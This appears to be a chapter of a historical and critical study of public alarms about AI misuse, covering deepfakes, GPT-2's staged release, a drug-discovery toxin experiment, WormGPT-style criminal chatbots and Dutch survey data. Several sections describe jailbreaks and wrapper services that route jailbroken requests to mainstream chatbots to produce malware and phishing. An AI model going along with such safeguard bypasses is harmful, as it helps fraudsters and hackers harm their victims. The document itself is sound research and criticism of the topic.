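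The useful defences were also fairly ordinary and general. An accurate list of computers, a law against breaking into them and a team to call during an outbreak help against nearly any attacker, including unforeseen ones. So the warnings of catastrophe in 2012 could still lead to a sensible framework, because its drafters had mostly ignored them.

They also needed someone to keep them going. CERT had a permanent home at a university and a steady supply of new incidents. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up in 1999 with help from the United Nations and the World Bank, had neither. On 29 February 2000, the day before the centre was due to close, the Senate committee published its final report and remarked that some similar body could be useful for future computer problems.

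## The first alarms about misuse of AI, 2017 to 2022

Until about 2018, people who studied AI's effects on society mostly worried about unintended harms such as biased algorithms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which built on a workshop at Oxford the year before, examined how people might misuse AI deliberately. Some of its 26 authors came from Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study catastrophic risks. Others worked at a digital rights group, a defence think tank, a security firm, or OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco.

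### A forecast with no attacks to go on

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so its forecast ran to about the start of 2023. Its central argument is that AI could lower the cost of the labour that attacks require. Ordinary phishing sends the same fake message to huge numbers of people, and hardly anyone falls for it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches a victim and writes something personal, works much better but takes skilled work, so attackers save it for valuable targets. Software that did the research and writing would remove that limit.

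As an invented example, suppose a personal message costs $50 of someone's time and works once in 20 tries. Each success then costs $1,000, so only people with more than that to steal are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost of a message to $1, each success costs $20 and nearly everyone becomes a target. The same reasoning applies to most attacks that need a lot of human effort.

Brundage and colleagues also wrote short fictional scenes. In one, ransomware called WannaLaugh infects hundreds of millions of devices. In another, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside identifies a finance minister by sight and kills her. In a third, police arrest a man because software flagged his angry posts. The researchers said the scenes weren't definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible in five years.

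The evidence was more modest. Security researchers had built a system that wrote tailored tweets with a high click rate, and others had trained software to disguise malicious files. The program that won a 2016 hacking contest between machines did badly against human experts. The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although they noted that victims often couldn't tell whether an attack had used it. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected such attacks within a year.

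The report acknowledged that it had evidence of what the software could do, but none that attackers were using it. The argument about labour costs could be sound without a documented attack, but it couldn't be used to predict when the software would be good enough for attackers to adopt.

### Deepfakes and the wrong victims

People were already misusing AI in a way that none of those scenarios covered. In the malicious use report's scenario about faked video, the victims are heads of state. On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" set up a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, the same month the report came out.

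Politicians and journalists both worried that deepfakes would threaten democracy. Congressional panels met to consider whether faked scandals would undermine it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) wrote that much of the media attention had gone to cyberattacks and threats to democracy. They counted deepfake videos but not news articles, so their claim about media attention was an impression.

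Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Pornography made up 96 per cent. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites another 802, leaving about 620 of other kinds. On the five leading deepfake pornography sites, every subject was a woman, and nearly all were actresses or musicians. On 14 YouTube channels that carried other deepfakes, politicians were 12 per cent of the subjects. If those channels were typical of the other 620 videos, very roughly 75 of the 14,678 showed a politician.

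The exact share depends on where the team looked. Quartz described the sources as YouTube and a collection of pornographic websites, which inevitably raised the share of pornography. The researchers also largely skipped the dark web and sites in other languages. But a political fake has to reach the public to have an effect, so a search of the open web probably didn't miss many important ones. It would have missed sexual fakes of private women that people shared only with each other.

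A count of videos doesn't measure harm either, since one convincing fake on the eve of an election could matter more than a thousand clips that nobody believes. It was therefore reasonable to prepare for one, but in 2019 the technology wasn't good enough. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that people had to willingly suspend disbelief to believe a face swap, as viewers of pornography do. Ajder told Fortune (2019) that indistinguishable fakes hadn't arrived on a large scale. Political deception fails if viewers can see that the video is fake, but a sexual video can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows. It was therefore predictable that sexual videos would do harm first. Coverage that put politics first ranked a possible harm above one that was already happening to hundreds of women.

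Deeptrace's best political example also counts against its argument that deepfakes themselves were destabilising politics. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon had not appeared in public for months, and the government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd, and a politician and many people on social media declared the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said that he had had a stroke. If the video was genuine, the idea of deepfakes helped to destabilise Gabon without an actual deepfake. Ajder and colleagues acknowledged that awareness of deepfakes was already doing damage, but they also used the case to support their argument.

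News outlets emphasised different harms even after the count was published. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened with real-world political crises before giving the 96 per cent figure. Vice reported that deepfakes were still mainly used to target and harass women.

Vice's technology site, Motherboard, had covered that harm early, and its coverage created an attention hazard. On 23 June 2019 an anonymous team released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Motherboard published a critical article on 27 June, which drew so many visitors to the app's website that it crashed within a day. The site had 545,162 visits that month, most of them probably in those 24 hours. The creators withdrew the app, saying that the world wasn't ready for it, but copies were already circulating, and the creators later sold the app to an anonymous buyer.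 The article got the official version taken down, but it also introduced the app to a large share of its users. Silence would not clearly have been better, since the app was on open sale and its targets had no other warning.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage for about a page in fairly natural English. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water, and it usually took a few tries to get a good sample.

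AI researchers normally published their models, but in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full version of GPT-2 "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a version about 8 per cent of the full size. Its list of possible misuses included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

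The popular version left out most of those qualifications and said that OpenAI had built an AI "too dangerous to release", a phrase that the announcement doesn't contain. Six months later, the headline of MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still emphasized the most alarming use, although the article itself was balanced.

Some researchers called the staged release of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2 and made his version public, argued that withholding the model slowed defenders more than imitators, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release would not help much because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the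 Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "all the fanfare".

Meanwhile, OpenAI released the model it had withheld in stages. In May it released a version about a quarter of the full size and began sharing larger versions with selected partners. In August it released a version half the full size, along with *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), a report on the staged release so far. It released the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

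By then OpenAI had results from a Cornell University survey, in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. For example, if a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also wrongly flag 495 written by people.

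OpenAI wrote that it had so far seen "no strong evidence" of GPT-2 being misused. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it couldn't know about every threat.

Nobody had reported any misuse of GPT-2 by November, but this doesn't show that holding it back worked. Cohen's copy was public by late August, and OpenAI's half-size model was nearly as convincing as the full one. The lack of reports suggests offenders had little use for the model, although two or three months is a short time to judge by.

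The suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity has some support. The GPT-2 announcement made OpenAI famous, and the page that warned of misuse also advertised jobs. But the 2018 report had already recommended exploring risk assessments before publication and restricted access to some models. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write that report, were among the seven people who wrote the announcement. Clark told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that since none existed, OpenAI was making one. On that account, OpenAI was practicing for higher-stakes work, which makes sense to do while little depends on the result.

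Both readings can be true, but later events better support the second. Three of the seven, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, went on to help found Anthropic, which in 2026 restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the rehearsal also made the next warning easier to dismiss, because many people heard one in 2019 and then saw nothing happen.

### Forty thousand molecules

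The next widely reported alarm came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had asked the company to give a conference talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused, which it had never considered. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally avoids those likely to be toxic. For the talk, its scientists set it to generate toxic ones instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new ones that it predicted would be deadlier.

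Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the exercise in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They withheld the details of the method. Ekins said in a later talk that Spiez approved the text before submission and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

The paper showed that someone could redirect an ordinary research tool towards harm quickly and cheaply. It didn't show that any of the new molecules was poisonous, because the team neither made nor tested them, or that anyone could make them in quantity or turn them into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found theory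 easier than practice. She thought new rules could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up the early stages.

The computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, made the sharpest criticism. He wrote that everyone in the field already knew the software could run in reverse, and that the obstacles to a chemical attack lie elsewhere. Toxicity is only one of several things a weapon needs, and existing agents are lethal enough that hardly anyone has a reason to look for new ones, so the software gave attackers almost no extra help. He feared that headlines about killer molecules would lead to rules that hampered medical research without stopping any attackers. His case is convincing for a government with a weapons programme, which already has chemists and known agents. It's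 less complete for the longer term, because he was judging the tools of 2022, which couldn't reliably tell a user whether a molecule was practical to make.

The researchers had pointed to that obstacle themselves. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports their warning that few checks existed on companies that make molecules to order. Better checks would help against poisoners whether or not they used AI, but it was the paper's striking figure of 40,000 that spread.

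Officials noticed quickly. Ekins lists contact with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022. The list also includes a June talk in Paris to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. An invitation to a workshop involving the global chemical weapons watchdog came the same month, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sent one in August. The FBI telephoned, and the State Department sponsored a trip to Brazil in 2023. This list comes from one participant and doesn't cover what the officials did afterwards.

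Ekins and his co-authors recommended controlling access to such tools, and one precedent they drew on was the waiting list OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. So the idea of restricting access had spread to another field within about three years. Ekins remains unsure about the paper. On one of his slides, he credits it with getting more people to engage with the problem and then asks, "should it have even happened?"

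### Criti-hype

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" as a critical term for this kind of alarm in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. LeCun (2023), a leading AI researcher then at Meta, summarised criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers while "feeding on and mirroring the hype" of its promoters. For example, a company claims that its product can persuade anyone of anything, and a critic replies that this is terrifying. Neither has checked whether the product works, and the critic's warning gives the company free publicity.

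Most coverage of deepfakes, according to IEEE Spectrum, featured seamless videos from leading academic labs, which kept their code private. The tools available to the public were hard to use and produced few convincing results. Reporters had judged what ordinary offenders could do by the best demonstrations.

In a 2024 follow-up, Vinsel complained that critics who say they care about harm keep choosing to study fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect whatever is hurting people now, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that AI "doomers" inflate the industry's importance and ignore its present harms, according to Eye.

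The weakness in the criti-hype argument is that a self-serving claim can still be true. OpenAI gained from people believing that GPT-2 wrote convincing prose, and the Cornell readers did find it fairly convincing. If a laboratory would call its new model dangerous whether or not it was, its warning carries no information, and a listener should return to their earlier view rather than conclude that the model is safe. Criti-hype is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the seller, but it can't replace that evidence. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object from the political left that calling something hype doesn't explain what is going on.

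In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) argue that alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts funding, and that legislators should hold off on new rules for generative AI until the panic fades. But people who play down a danger have motives too, and businesses that sell AI would benefit from that advice. A bigger problem is that Grady and Castro chose printed books, recorded music and films as precedents. Critics of all three turned out to be mostly mistaken, and improving these technologies does not make them better at fraud or hacking.

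## WormGPT, FraudGPT and the criminal chatbots of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people on hacking forums soon tried to use it for crime. It refused many of their requests, so they traded jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. This created an opportunity for criminals to sell or share dark AI tools, which are chatbots advertised as having no safeguards. WormGPT, the one that made the news, was on sale for about six weeks in the summer of 2023.

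### From advertisement to headline

A seller calling himself Last advertised WormGPT on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a busy market in criminal tools. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, reports that he announced it there as a work in progress in March 2023, while Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates the launch to 28 June. Last promised buyers help with "all sorts of illegal stuff", at prices from €100 for a month to €5,000 for a private installation. At that point, only Last was vouching for WormGPT, and he wanted it to sound as dangerous as possible.

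On 13 July 2023, SlashNext, a Californian company that sells protection against phishing, published a write-up of WormGPT by Daniel Kelley, a reformed hacker working with the company. Security Boulevard reprinted it as *WormGPT* (2023). Kelley had gained access to the tool and described one experiment, in which he asked it to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. He called the results "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive". He didn't compare the email with one from ChatGPT or a human fraudster, or report testing it on anyone. The post ended by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's product.

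Kelley's first recommendation was staff training. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext Report Shows How Cybercriminals Use Generative AI* (2023) reports that SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, thought no amount of training was likely to catch such emails and that companies now needed AI to fight AI.

News outlets picked up the story at once. On 13 July, SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) reported that hackers were already using WormGPT and that it was "significantly increasing the success rate" of their attacks, though Kelley hadn't measured a success rate. The article also dated WormGPT to 2021, but that was when its underlying language model came out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Tool WormGPT Enables Convincing Fake Emails For BEC Attacks* called it a "powerful weapon", citing SlashNext, and the headline of PC Gamer's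 *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* included a monthly price.

More than 100 news websites covered WormGPT, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, which quotes a headline saying that the tool was "Secretly Entering Emails, Raiding Banks". The headline described actual damage, but Kelley had shown only a modest capability.

Imitators appeared within days. On 22 July a seller called CanadianKingpin12 began advertising FraudGPT on the messaging service Telegram. The security company Netenrich publicised it based on his promotional material and did not report testing it. Netenrich also wrongly gave WormGPT's launch date as 13 July, the day SlashNext made it famous.

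Sancho and Ciancaglini found that CanadianKingpin12 claimed more than 3,000 successful users. Outpost24 found that he had also claimed more than 3,000 sales of illegal goods and services since 2019, so he may have reused the number.

Kelley then posed as a customer. According to Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023), CanadianKingpin12 told him that FraudGPT was much better than WormGPT and that two more chatbots were on the way. This gave SlashNext a second story, based on the seller's claims. The name of one promised chatbot, DarkBERT, was suspicious. Datanami's *From WormGPT to DarkBERT* (2023) points out that the real DarkBERT was a South Korean security firm's unreleased research model, trained on text from the dark web to fight cybercrime.

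The journalist Brian Krebs, who stood to benefit from a story but did not sell email filters, investigated the person selling WormGPT. In an interview published on Krebs on Security on 8 August 2023, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer whom Krebs had identified from old usernames said that roughly 200 customers had paid. He claimed that he wasn't doing it for the money, that he had started blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, and that he wanted WormGPT to be known as uncensored rather than criminal. Krebs checked these claims against the man's forum posts and found that in late July, under the name Last, he was still telling buyers that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would almost certainly miss.

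WormGPT closed the same day or the next, depending on the source. The closing notice gave media attention as the reason, but Krebs had just published the seller's real name, which probably influenced the decision too. Some buyers had paid for a year. CanadianKingpin12 had begun deleting his advertisements on 3 August, and Outpost24 concluded that none of these tools had worked for more than a month and a half.

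### What the buyers were getting

WormGPT seems to have been a real product. It ran on GPT-J, an open model that anyone can download and run. GPT-J was then two years old and far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT. The seller said he had trained it further on material about malware, but he never disclosed the data. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only custom model for sale on Hack Forums.

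Researchers doubted that the seller CanadianKingpin12 had any models of his own. Building one would have taken a dedicated team months, and he was offering four (FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT) within days of each other. The researchers could find only promotional material and demonstration videos. They thought the products were probably wrappers, which send a customer's question to a mainstream chatbot together with a jailbreak and return the answer.

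Evil-GPT, which appeared on 9 August as a $10 alternative to WormGPT, seemed to be a wrapper. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it might still be a bargain if it came with a working jailbreak and an account that police couldn't trace to the buyer. Most of the people they had found using ChatGPT could already program and were using it to work faster, which hardly supports their claim that anyone "with a broken moral compass" could now create malware without knowing how to code.

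The security company Sophos read posts on four criminal forums for its report *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Sophos found eight more tools like WormGPT, but many forum members doubted that they worked and some called the sellers scammers. Members had generated a few malicious programs with AI, none of them novel or sophisticated. Beginners often couldn't get past a chatbot's refusals or understand the errors in the code it gave them. One forum's own ChatGPT-based assistant refused to help members write malware.

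Sophos acknowledged that four forums are a small sample and that people don't necessarily post about their crimes. It also said nobody knew how far WormGPT had contributed to real attacks. But Sophos, like Trend Micro, sells protection and had no commercial reason to play down the threat, and it had expected to find more than it did.

### The 212 services

The most thorough check was *Malla*, by Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University (2024). They searched nine underground markets and forums using 145 keywords related to language models. Among 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, they found 25 advertising a total of 14 criminal chatbot services.

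Of the 212 "real-world" services in the study's headline figure, 198 were free chatbots that people had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites that let users customise mainstream models. To qualify, a bot had to look suspicious and give at least one usable answer to a malicious request in three attempts. That is a reasonable test of capability, but it makes 212 a poor measure of the number of criminal businesses.

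The team tried to obtain all 14 commercial services and got nine. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT and received nothing. A vendor of DarkBERT became suspicious and refused to sell when the team asked how well it worked. Impostors were also using the WormGPT name, so the failed purchase doesn't prove that the original seller cheated his customers. On 21 July he had warned that anyone selling it outside his two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer.

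Lin and colleagues then gave the nine tools 31 malicious requests, three times each. They checked whether the code compiled and whether the phishing emails were readable and got past a spam filter.

| Service | Price | What it ran on | Code that compiled | Readable emails that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $65 a month | OpenAI model | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI model | 65% | 13% |
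| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI model | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI model | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreaks | 29% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI model | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Open model | 21% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreaks | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI model | 5% | 0% |

Some of these tools worked, though higher prices did not reliably mean better quality. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus scanners, flagged none of the code from EscapeGPT that compiled. New code often passes because scanners rely partly on recognising old code. But when two security professionals examined 30 programs that had passed, drawn from both paid and free services, they judged 26 to be malicious, including some that stole browser cookies or deleted files. EscapeGPT also produced working phishing pages every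 time.

The tools did badly at harder tasks. The team asked them for programs to attack two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software and received 50 programs. Only 22 compiled, and none worked. Several just printed a description of the flaw. On a training site of deliberately vulnerable programs, seven of 39 attempts succeeded.

The chatbots' phishing emails weren't especially convincing either. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults genuine emails, ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, and phishing emails from the criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69 per cent of the ordinary ones. For fake websites, the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. The chatbots tended to make crude, urgent demands for account details, while human fraudsters more often tried to start a conversation.

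Participants were wary, since they also suspected nearly four in ten of the genuine emails, and they couldn't see sender addresses or links. The result counts against Harr's claim that people couldn't learn to spot such messages, because participants spotted most of them with no training from the researchers. It doesn't directly refute Kelley, because the team never obtained WormGPT.

The tools also depended heavily on the companies whose safeguards their sellers claimed to bypass. Six of the nine ran on OpenAI's models, including older ones with weaker restrictions. When OpenAI retired two of these older models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March, five of the nine tools had stopped working, including the four best at writing code. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting them would have suggested that the market was thriving.

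The free bots lasted longer. Lin and colleagues reported them to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, but in March 2024, 70 per cent of those on Poe and 86 per cent of those on FlowGPT were still available. The bots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, almost three times the average for a sample of popular ordinary bots. Nobody knows how many of those uses came from criminals rather than curious people. The 198 free bots on public websites had no scary name to put in a headline, but they were probably a better target than WormGPT for anyone worried about misuse.

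### The seller's complaint

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a University of Cambridge study of cybercrime forums, quotes a statement from the purported developers of a "much-reported" criminal chatbot that had left the market. The developers complain that the media's portrayal is harming them. They say their product is "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. They ask why journalists don't report that.

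The Cambridge researchers withhold the product's name and date the post to the second quarter of 2024. But Outpost24 and Sophos both quote nearly the same words from WormGPT's August 2023 shutdown notice, so the product is almost certainly WormGPT, and the later post may be a copy.

The complaint is odd coming from a seller who had advertised the product as a criminal's best friend. He had also told buyers that WormGPT was better than a jailbroken ChatGPT, which he called unreliable. He had reason to exaggerate while he was selling WormGPT and to play it down after Krebs named him, so his claims are weak evidence either way.

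Still, the evidence mostly supports the second version. GPT-J was a weak model, and the rival products were largely ChatGPT under another name. Lin and colleagues compared malicious code from five of those rivals with code obtained from GPT-3.5 using free, public jailbreaks. On average, the paid services' code resembled the jailbreak code slightly more than it resembled code from the other paid services. If buyers could have got similar help for free, the uplift from these products was close to zero, regardless of their capabilities.

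### How the coverage fed the market

The dates suggest that press coverage and the market for criminal chatbots may have encouraged each other. SlashNext's write-up and the first headlines came out on 13 July. The next day the seller opened a second sales thread on Exploit, a Russian-language forum used by more serious criminals. On 20 July two cryptocurrency addresses that Lin and colleagues linked to WormGPT began receiving money. FraudGPT appeared on 22 July, DarkBARD and DarkBERT on 26 July, WolfGPT on 28 July and XXXGPT on 29 July. The Indiana team counted two listings for criminal chatbots at the start of this period and 12 by the end of August.

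Sellers used WormGPT's name to explain their own products. Evil-GPT's seller, for example, described it as an alternative to WormGPT. Security companies then wrote about the new tools, and reporters described a growing wave of them, which attracted more sellers. A reader commenting on Krebs's interview noticed this at the time and blamed journalists for increasing sales of an unremarkable program by calling it scary.

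The two addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments, an average of about $337. The payments continued until 12 September, five weeks after WormGPT closed. Impostors may have collected some of that money, and some buyers presumably got nothing, as the researchers did. When the product was fake, the publicity mainly helped criminals defraud each other.

Coverage didn't start the market. CodeGPT was on sale in April 2023, and WormGPT had attracted plenty of interest on Hack Forums before SlashNext noticed it. With ChatGPT in the news every day, somebody would have tried to sell a malicious version anyway. The sequence is good evidence that publicity sped up the imitation, but weaker evidence that it increased total crime.

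Publicity could also shut a seller down. It drew Krebs's attention, and WormGPT shut down within about a day of the interview. The July coverage had repeated what the product was supposed to do, as an advertisement would, while Krebs found out who was selling it. Reporters who want to cover the next such tool without promoting it could start by trying to buy it.

The coverage was a fairly mild attention hazard. Would-be fraudsters read in the headlines that an uncensored chatbot would make them rich, which sent them towards a product worse than what they could get free. As with al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax, the exaggeration may have wasted some offenders' time. Others will have learned from the same coverage that jailbreaks existed and were free.

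### Was it a moral panic?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first criterion is concern. If more than 100 news websites covered one criminal chatbot within weeks, concern about these chatbots clearly rose. But news coverage reflects what editors think will interest people, so it can't show how worried the public was about WormGPT in particular.

There was also hostility, but it was strangely directed at a piece of software, which was called an "evil twin" and "devoid of morals", as people might describe a folk devil. The programmer behind it, meanwhile, got an interview in which he described himself as "an open book".

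There was little agreement about these chatbots. By August, Loeb & Loeb's *Cybercriminals Now Touting Criminal Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that some researchers suspected the tools were a trick to defraud criminals, and DarkOwl's *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* (2023) reported scepticism despite the coverage. Much of the doubt came from criminals and from security companies, which are assumed to profit from alarm.

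Coverage of WormGPT should be judged against what people could have known in July 2023. They had a seller's promises and one alarming email, but no known victims, so the claim that WormGPT was raiding banks was clearly out of proportion. The mistake was to attach to one bad product the more general worry that chatbots would help fraudsters write better emails in more languages. That worry was reasonable even then. In April, the makers of GoMailPro, a mass-mailing program popular with spammers, had announced that it could draft messages with ChatGPT.

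The alarm was certainly volatile. It started suddenly in mid-July, and the tool that caused it was gone within a month. But unlike the Mods and Rockers, the tool's name stayed in view, because sellers and security companies still had a use for it.

WormGPT clearly meets some of the criteria for a moral panic but not consensus, which puts it closer to the would-be panics on Cohen's list. It looks more like a scare within one industry that the general press repeated.

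### A brand name for other people's models

Later accounts of the episode tend to claim more than the evidence from 2023 supports. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as generating malware and ransomware, although Trend Micro had found no proof that any of them worked. Information Security Buzz calls WormGPT a version of ChatGPT with the censorship removed and says it flourished for two months, but WormGPT was a different model and lasted 41 days. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, "the damage was already done" by the time WormGPT closed. If that means harm to victims, checks made at the time had found none.

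Sellers later used the WormGPT name for better products. Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models* describes two WormGPT variants that researchers examined in 2025. One used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The other, keanu-WormGPT, used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The sellers had mostly just given the models new instructions, though the Mixtral version may also have had some extra training.

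The sellers of 2025 had probably done less work than the Portuguese programmer, but they offered more capable models because mainstream models had improved. A warning about "WormGPT" could therefore become more accurate without any progress by criminals. What defenders can do also depends on which model a seller uses. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close the seller's account, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

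Hughes and colleagues found that since early 2024 forum members had talked less about specialised criminal chatbots and more about jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024 members increasingly complained that jailbreaks stopped working within days. Some began running open models on their own computers, which were slower and generally worse but didn't change suddenly.

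## What the public came to fear, 2022 to 2026

A study must measure news coverage and public opinion together to find out whether coverage frightens people. Few studies do this, although theorists of moral panic have blamed the press since the 1970s.

### Dutch readers and ChatGPT

Dubèl and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam questioned a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. The panel began with 2,216 people, chosen to reflect the population by gender, age, education and region. The team discarded careless answers and excluded anyone who said they had forgotten that ChatGPT existed. That left 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last.

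The team also collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news outlets published over the same months. Software translated each sentence about ChatGPT into English and labeled it positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched a human coder's fairly well on 100 test sentences.

To estimate how much of this coverage each person had seen, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week the person read an outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had run in the previous four weeks. They then added up the results for all the outlets. Someone who read only one newspaper, five days a week, would score 50 if it had run ten articles. The researchers calculated exposure to negative or positive coverage in a similar way.

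| Round (2023) | Had heard of ChatGPT | Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Expected direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Among people who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, those with fairly heavy news exposure had an estimated 54 per cent chance of learning about it by the next survey round, against 45 per cent for those with fairly light exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on opinions. People whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT did not become significantly more likely to think it would make society worse.

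The overall tone of Dutch press coverage of ChatGPT stayed level, while the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. Dubèl and colleagues concluded that there had been no moral panic in the press or among the people they surveyed.

They also report that opinions became slightly more favourable, but this finding is less secure. Their model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the trend seems to start from the low point in spring. Over the whole period, the average moved from 3.58 to 3.59. Both are a little below the midpoint of 4, so the Dutch expected mild harm at both the start and the end of the year.

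The spring dip may reflect a change in who answered the questions rather than the start of a panic, though it came at about the time of a widely reported open letter, in March 2023, that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The survey put these questions only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, and many more people had heard of it by the second round than by the first. The newcomers may just have been gloomier than the enthusiasts who had heard of it in January.

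These findings don't fit well with the claim that the media cause technology panics. In the Netherlands, press coverage made people aware of ChatGPT but apparently had little influence on their opinion of it. The study can't rule out a broader effect, though, because it compares heavy readers with light ones. If everyone picked up the same worries from television, colleagues and social media, the two groups would look alike. The study also measured reading habits only once, at the beginning. And since no panic occurred, it couldn't test what the press does during one.

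They offer three explanations for why there was no panic. ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than the vulnerable groups that panics are usually about. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology more calmly. Or the panic hadn't happened yet, and might come once children were using chatbots heavily.

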